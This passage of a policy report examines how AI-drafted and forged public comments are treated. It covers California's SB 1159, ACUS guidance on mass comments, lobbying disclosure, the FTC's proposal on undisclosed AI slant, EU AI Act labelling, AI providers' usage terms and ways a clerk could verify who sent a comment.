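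Machine reading also benefits the public. If a model correctly groups 20,000 reworded letters under one argument, the sponsor gains nothing by rewording them, and the official has time for the other comments. At a federal agency, where one good comment is legally as strong as a thousand copies, this could remove much of the incentive to flood a docket. It would reduce that incentive less at a city council, where members may still ask how many people wrote.

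Before finalising a rule, an agency could publish the arguments it found in the comments, list the comments it filed under each, and give people two weeks to report anything missing. A warehouse worker who had written about her injury could then see whether the agency had summarised her account as a request for clearer definitions. This would add time and invite another round of automated letters, so the agency might accept only corrections to its summary.

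Federal advice on such choices is still in preparation. In April 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends improvements to agency procedure, announced that it was seeking a consultant on processing public comments (Notice & Comment, *ACUS Update*, 2026). In October, it asked for public input on how agencies should process comments.

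## Laws, provider terms and identity checks

Quiet Mornings could deceive its council by sending a letter in the name of a neighbour who never agreed to it, or by presenting an assistant's text as a resident's own. It could also conceal funding it received from a maker of battery-powered blowers, or leave seven of ten studies out of its brief. Current rules deal mostly with the forged letter. A few require disclosure of sponsorship or machine authorship in particular settings, and hardly any cover a brief that is true but one-sided.

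### California's SB 1159

California's governor approved SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows no vote against it at any stage. The act has no urgency clause and sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the final text of California's SB 1159, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems, autonomous agents and robots no longer count as a "person" or "member of the public" in seven state laws, including those on rulemaking, open meetings, public records and environmental review. Companies and associations still do. The practical effect may be small. No agency was treating AI as a person, according to a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159* (2026). Someone also has to start an AI agent, and an agency could treat that person as the commenter.

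The act protects people who use AI for their own participation, including through assistive technology for disabilities, so a gardener whose chatbot turns her notes into clear English can send her letter. This applies only if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The act sets no numerical limit. The protection surely covers a resident who writes to the council twice a month, but may not cover one whose AI agent objects to every planning application in the county. It doesn't mention organisations, though the act doesn't stop them from drafting their own comments with AI.

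A separate section, 8319, forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. This would cover a letter that Quiet Mornings' assistant wrote in the name of an unwilling or invented neighbour. It would not cover a resident who approves the assistant's draft and sends it, even if she never learns who paid for the tool.

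The ban applies only if the forger used AI, which the act defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A script that fills blanks from a list of synonyms, like the one behind many of the 2017 net neutrality comments, probably falls outside that definition. The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, cited the campaign against Southern California's gas-appliance rules as a reason for the law, but CiviClick's chief executive says the firm did not use its AI tools in that campaign. If he is right, section 8319 would not have applied even if every message had been forged, and prosecutors would have needed an ordinary fraud or impersonation law.

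Section 8319 also doesn't clearly cover a tool that reverses a real person's opinion, as the Paramount letter tool did with Rachel Antell's. If a less careful user had pressed Send, a natural person would have engaged with the agency, and only the opinion in the letter would have been false.

The final text of the section specifies no penalty for breaking the ban and no body to enforce it, though an agency could cite the section when setting aside a forged comment. At an early hearing, Cabaldon said there was "nothing to enforce in the bill", according to Citizen Portal, but that was before the Assembly committee added the ban in June.

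Two other laws might have filled the gaps. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) records that an early version of the bill also amended the Political Reform Act, which governs campaign money and lobbying in California. The final version does not amend it. California has also had a law against deceptive bots since 2018, but it covers only bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), so it does not cover a bot that lobbies a city council.

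### Who decides that a commenter is human?

Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that officials would have to decide, without clear criteria, which comments came from people, and that they could not do this accurately without invading commenters' privacy. California's open-meetings law for local bodies lets people comment anonymously or under an alias. The group did not want residents to worry that the government would now respond to unwelcome speech by saying "you're not human, you're an AI".

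The First Amendment Coalition, which defends press freedom and access to records, feared that an agency could ignore someone's comment or records request by declaring them an AI. It also defended researchers who use AI to send the same request to many agencies. Both groups said agencies could already ask people to narrow burdensome requests, and that fraudulent bulk mail existed long before AI.

The committee's June amendments partly addressed this by protecting people's own use of AI, but they did not settle who decides, on what evidence, or how a resident can appeal. The volume condition also creates a difficulty for the researchers. Reporters routinely ask all 58 California counties for the same record, but few natural persons ordinarily send that many requests. Section 8319 raises less concern because it requires a knowing falsehood, and a reporter using her own name hasn't told one.

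The act lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to find out whether AI is present. The standard for that tool comes from the state's AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI developers to offer a free way to check whether their systems made a piece of audio, an image or a video. A clerk could use such a tool to check a suspicious video from a council meeting, but it would not help with most public comments, which are text.

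### Federal advice on mass comments

No federal law resembles SB 1159, but the Administrative Conference of the United States issued advice on the subject before ChatGPT existed. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) distinguishes between mass comments, which people submit in large volumes, often as part of a campaign; computer-generated comments, whose substance comes from software; and falsely attributed comments, which carry the name of someone who did not submit them. It warns agencies against treating all three alike.

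For mass comments, the Conference recommends software that groups duplicates and suggests that agencies invite organisers to submit one comment with many signatures. Agencies should flag computer-generated comments where feasible and use a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that a human is submitting. People should be able to report a comment that falsely carries their name, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove the comment or their name. If the agency relies on a falsely attributed comment, it should keep an anonymous version in the docket, since the comment can still contain accurate information.

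The advice is not binding, and the category of computer-generated comments is less useful than it was in 2021, when such comments were unusual. It could now include a letter that a resident asked an assistant to write, then read and agreed with. Flagging that letter as computer-generated would give the agency little evidence of whether she meant it.

The recommendation also does not address how much weight a large number of comments deserves. Members of the Conference disagreed about this in statements published alongside it. Richard Pierce wrote that all these problems came solely from the false belief that rulemaking is a vote, and he wanted agencies to discourage mass comments. He cited the New York attorney general's finding that the fake net neutrality comments were split roughly equally between the two sides. One college student had filed 7.7 million of them.

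Nina Mendelson argued that the law invites "views" as well as data, and that many rules depend on values, such as how much an accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of a wheelchair user. Companies hire lawyers to write their comments, and agencies treat the views in them as the company's own. She thought residents who send a group's text deserved the same treatment. Her argument would also apply to AI drafts, as long as the resident has seen the text and chosen to send it.

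Marcum and Haddad used archived copies of Regulations.gov to find out when its faulty comment counter was repaired (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). On 4 September the General Services Administration, which runs the site, stopped asking how many people an attached file represented, and on 10 September it relabelled the count. Marcum and Haddad put the true number of comments on the grants rule at just over 164,000, about a third of the figure in the press. The repair prevents false totals without checking anyone's identity, but it also removed the place where an honest organiser could state how many people had signed.

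The Conference's October request for input on comment processing is open until 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Administrative Conference Adopts Three Recommendations for Better Government*. The project includes the AI tools that agencies use, and according to the Notice & Comment announcement, the full Conference is scheduled to consider it in December 2027 or June 2028. New federal advice is therefore at least a year away, and it too will be voluntary.

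### Lobbying disclosure

Lobbying law is the main American tool against hidden sponsorship, but it regulates people and money rather than documents. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. An organisation with such an employee generally has to register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Its reports list the issues it lobbied on, the chambers or agencies it contacted and how much it spent, but not its drafts or prompts.

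Federal lobbying law usually does not cover a drafting tool, because software is not a paid individual and the company that sells it does not contact officials for the customer. Research and drafting count as lobbying activity when they support a lobbyist's contacts, so a registered group has to include their cost in the spending it reports. But comments submitted in response to a Federal Register notice are not lobbying contacts, and neither are campaigns that urge the public to write to Congress, so the law does not cover most of the mass campaigns for which these tools are best suited.

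AI drafting could reduce lobbying disclosure. A quarter has about 520 working hours, so an employee reaches the 20% threshold at 104 hours. Suppose she used to spend 120 hours on calls, research and letters, and an assistant cuts that to 60. Her share falls from 23% to 12%, and she is no longer a lobbyist under the Act, although officials receive the same letters. If nobody else in the organisation qualifies as a lobbyist, it can stop reporting. The software hardly affects the spending test either, since an individual Change Agent licence costs only $450 a quarter.

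States and cities have their own rules, and some reach further. Washington State, for example, requires sponsors of larger grassroots lobbying campaigns to register and report their spending. Quiet Mornings would need to check its city's rules, which would probably exempt unpaid volunteers. If the battery-blower company paid a consultant to run the campaign, the consultant might have to register.

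The Supreme Court upheld an earlier federal lobbying disclosure law in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), after reading it narrowly. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in a case about a woman who had handed out her own. A law meant to expose hidden campaigns is therefore more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if it requires paid organisers to identify themselves than if it requires every resident to.

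### The FTC and undisclosed slant

The one proposal aimed directly at slant comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceiving consumers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how that ban applies to AI models, and in July 2026 it proposed a policy statement. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that companies may be deceiving consumers if they steer an AI system towards undisclosed ideological aims instead of what users request or reasonably expect. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) made clear that it had state laws in mind and singled out Colorado's AI law, which it said appears to force companies to alter their models' output.

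Disclosure is important for a mission-tuned assistant. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. National Law Review (2026) adds that the disclosure must be prominent and strong enough to counter any contrary impression from the marketing or the product's design. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) says companies should repeat the disclosure.

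Change Agent advertises its progressive bias, so it has a good defence for taking that side, though it is less certain that the defence covers everything the tool does. In Reed Smith's reading, the FTC assumes that users expect truth and accuracy, and wants companies to disclose when their systems put other objectives first. A customer who has read the advertising would expect progressive arguments, but might not expect the tool to drop seven studies or state a false figure. GIPPR would have been more exposed, since its founder came to call it "fair and balanced".

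The proposal would do little for a city official, because it protects consumers who use an AI product and she only receives a letter that someone else wrote with one. The FTC also has limited power over nonprofits, so it generally cannot act against groups such as Open Paws and Faunalytics, although it can act against some trade associations that serve their members' financial interests. If Quiet Mornings gave residents the second of its two prompts, the one presented as a neutral adviser, it would mislead them in just the way the proposal describes, but the FTC would probably have no power over a volunteer group.

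In its comment, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the statement (EFF, 2026). It argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the required disclaimers would make this worse. It also warned that vague terms would let officials put informal pressure on AI companies. The objection is persuasive for advocacy tools because people disagree about which omissions are ideological. Under one president, the FTC might find slant in an assistant that stresses the harms of factory farming, and under the next, in one that stresses the price of meat.

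The FTC's policy statement would have little legal force on its own, and the agency would still have to prove deception in each case. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a policy statement the least binding form of agency guidance, though it advises clients to review their tools and disclosures.

### Europe's label for AI text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to label text they produce with AI if it is "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but within Article 50 the delay covered only a separate duty for makers of existing AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is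 higher.

Most advocacy groups could avoid the label, because text doesn't need it if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A think tank meets both conditions if its analyst reads and corrects an AI-drafted brief and the think tank publishes it under its own name. The exception also makes the label more informative than a plain AI notice, because the label would mark only text that nobody had reviewed or taken responsibility for. However, the Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be, so publishers might be able to avoid the label after only a hurried skim.

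The duty fits private letters poorly because a letter to a member of parliament isn't published to inform the public. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use, so the duty doesn't apply to a resident who writes for herself. A consultation response that a ministry later posts online is harder to classify.

None of this reveals a sponsor, but a separate EU regulation on political advertising, in force for most purposes since October 2025, requires political advertisements to name who paid for them. It covers paid messages designed to influence legislation or regulation as well as elections. A European version of the Paramount campaign might have had to name its funder in the advertisements that recruited letter-writers, though the letters themselves could still have omitted the name.

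### What the AI companies allow

Change Agent tells customers that the providers of the big models ban political use, which would be a good reason to buy its own model. The claim best fits OpenAI, whose usage policies, in effect since October 2025, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, along with election interference, spam and impersonation. The policies don't define lobbying. Read literally, the ban could cover a resident who asks ChatGPT for a letter to her council, and House staff who use it to draft bills are doing something close to what the ban describes. Many people evidently use ChatGPT in these ways anyway, so a group that relies on it depends on OpenAI tolerating such use.

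Anthropic had a similar ban until September 2025, when it replaced its broad prohibition on lobbying and campaign content with narrower rules. The revised policy permits ordinary political writing and policy research. It still forbids political movements that misrepresent their source or scale, mass automated messages to officials that conceal their artificial origin, and the targeting of voters. Under these terms, Quiet Mornings could use Claude to write a brief for the ban it wants, but not to generate 500 letters and present them as the work of 500 residents.

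Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, last revised in December 2024, has no general ban on lobbying. It forbids impersonating someone to deceive, making misleading claims about government or democratic processes, and passing off AI output as wholly human work with intent to deceive. The last rule is one of the few that cover the use of AI to write private letters.

Change Agent's claim matches OpenAI's written terms and Anthropic's old ones, but not Google's. A sponsor should check the current terms before building anything, because these companies revise them often. None of the three companies treats slant alone as a violation. Their policies differ mainly over whether open advocacy needs permission, and the narrower ones come closer to distinguishing arguing for a cause from deceiving people about who is speaking.

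A provider can act much faster than a regulator. OpenAI cut off TUSK's chatbot, GIPPR, within about a month of its launch, and TUSK had no court to appeal to. But a provider sees only its own part of a campaign. It may know that a customer requested 20,000 versions of a letter, but it can't tell whether 20,000 people read and approved them.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers, so the developer never sees the prompts and has no account to close. Some developers still set conditions. Meta's licence terms for Llama prohibit impersonation and presenting the model's output as human-written, and Meta could sue if it discovered a breach. Other models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3, come with a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict how people use them. Change Agent retrains open models, so OpenAI's ban on lobbying doesn't apply to it, but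 its customers are still subject to laws on fraud and false identity.

### Checking who sent a comment

A city clerk with 300 letters about leaf blowers needs some way to apply these rules. The methods available to her detect different things.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to anonymous speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | A forged letter that uses someone's real address | Addresses that the campaign controls | Small |
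| Identity login | Invented people and most stolen names | Hidden sponsors, and people who approve text without reading it | Large |
| Random sampling | Widespread forgery in a batch | Which of the unchecked letters are forged | Small for most people |
| AI detection | Text that a model probably wrote | Forgeries by hand or from templates | Small, but it puts honest AI users under suspicion |

With email confirmation, the council sends a link to the email address on each letter and counts the letter only after someone clicks. If a campaign has used a neighbour's name and real email address, the message alerts her and she can object. If it has used her name with an email address of its own, the campaign receives the link and can click it automatically. This is a realistic problem, since some of the messages against the gas-appliance rules came from a single CiviClick address. The council also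 won't count letters from genuine residents who miss the email, and more will miss it if it arrives weeks later. The clerk should send it within seconds and include the full text of the letter so that the resident can check that it still states her opinion.

A login that checks identity documents would stop most invented and stolen names, but it would also keep out more real residents than the other options. Kaniz Fatima and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial services that compare a selfie with an identity card, using 3,991 people. One that performed evenly across demographic groups still rejected about 10.5% of genuine users. At that rate, a check on 20,000 real residents would turn away about 2,100 of them on the first attempt. People without current documents could not use the login at all. Losing anonymity would also silence some of the people with the most to report, such as a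 gardener whose employer ignores the city's noise limits, or a tenant complaining about a landlord.

Sampling asks much less of the public. The clerk picks letters at random and asks the people named whether they sent them. If a share p of the letters is forged, and she gets n truthful replies from a random selection, her chance of finding at least one forgery is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% are forged, 29 replies give her a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery. If only 1% are, she needs 299 replies. At the rate the Southern California agency got replies, she would need to contact about 1,000 people to hear from 29. She will also miss some forgeries because invented people never reply. Telephone calls or visits might get more replies in a small town than the agency's emails did.

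Detection software has improved, but whether AI wrote a text is a less useful question. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran 91 essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which on average labelled 61% of them as AI-written. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on passages of medium length or longer. Many letters to a council are shorter than those passages, and a writer can also edit the output or run it through a tool made to evade detectors.

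Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show the clerk which letters were sent without consent. Suppose she has 10,000 letters. A campaign forged 500 of them with AI, and 40% of the other 9,500 came from residents who used AI to help them write. The detector would flag 4,300 letters, of which only 500, or about 12%, are forged. If she set aside everything it flagged, she would discard 3,800 real opinions along with the 500 forgeries, and people who struggle to write in English would probably be among the most affected.

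Checking the organiser would be cheaper than checking every resident. The federal comment website already has a separate channel for bulk submissions, which the Administrative Conference of the United States says helps agencies manage comments from identifiable senders. A council could set up something similar. Anyone who delivers more than, say, 50 letters would register, name the sponsor, supply the text that residents saw, and record who sent each letter and when. An auditor could check a sample of those records without publishing anyone's name. Residents who write for themselves would not have to show identification. A dishonest campaign could split its letters among many accounts to stay under the limit, so the clerk would still need to require email confirmation and check an occasional sample. Quiet Mornings could comply in an evening, since its page would only need to save each letter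 and the time its author sent it.
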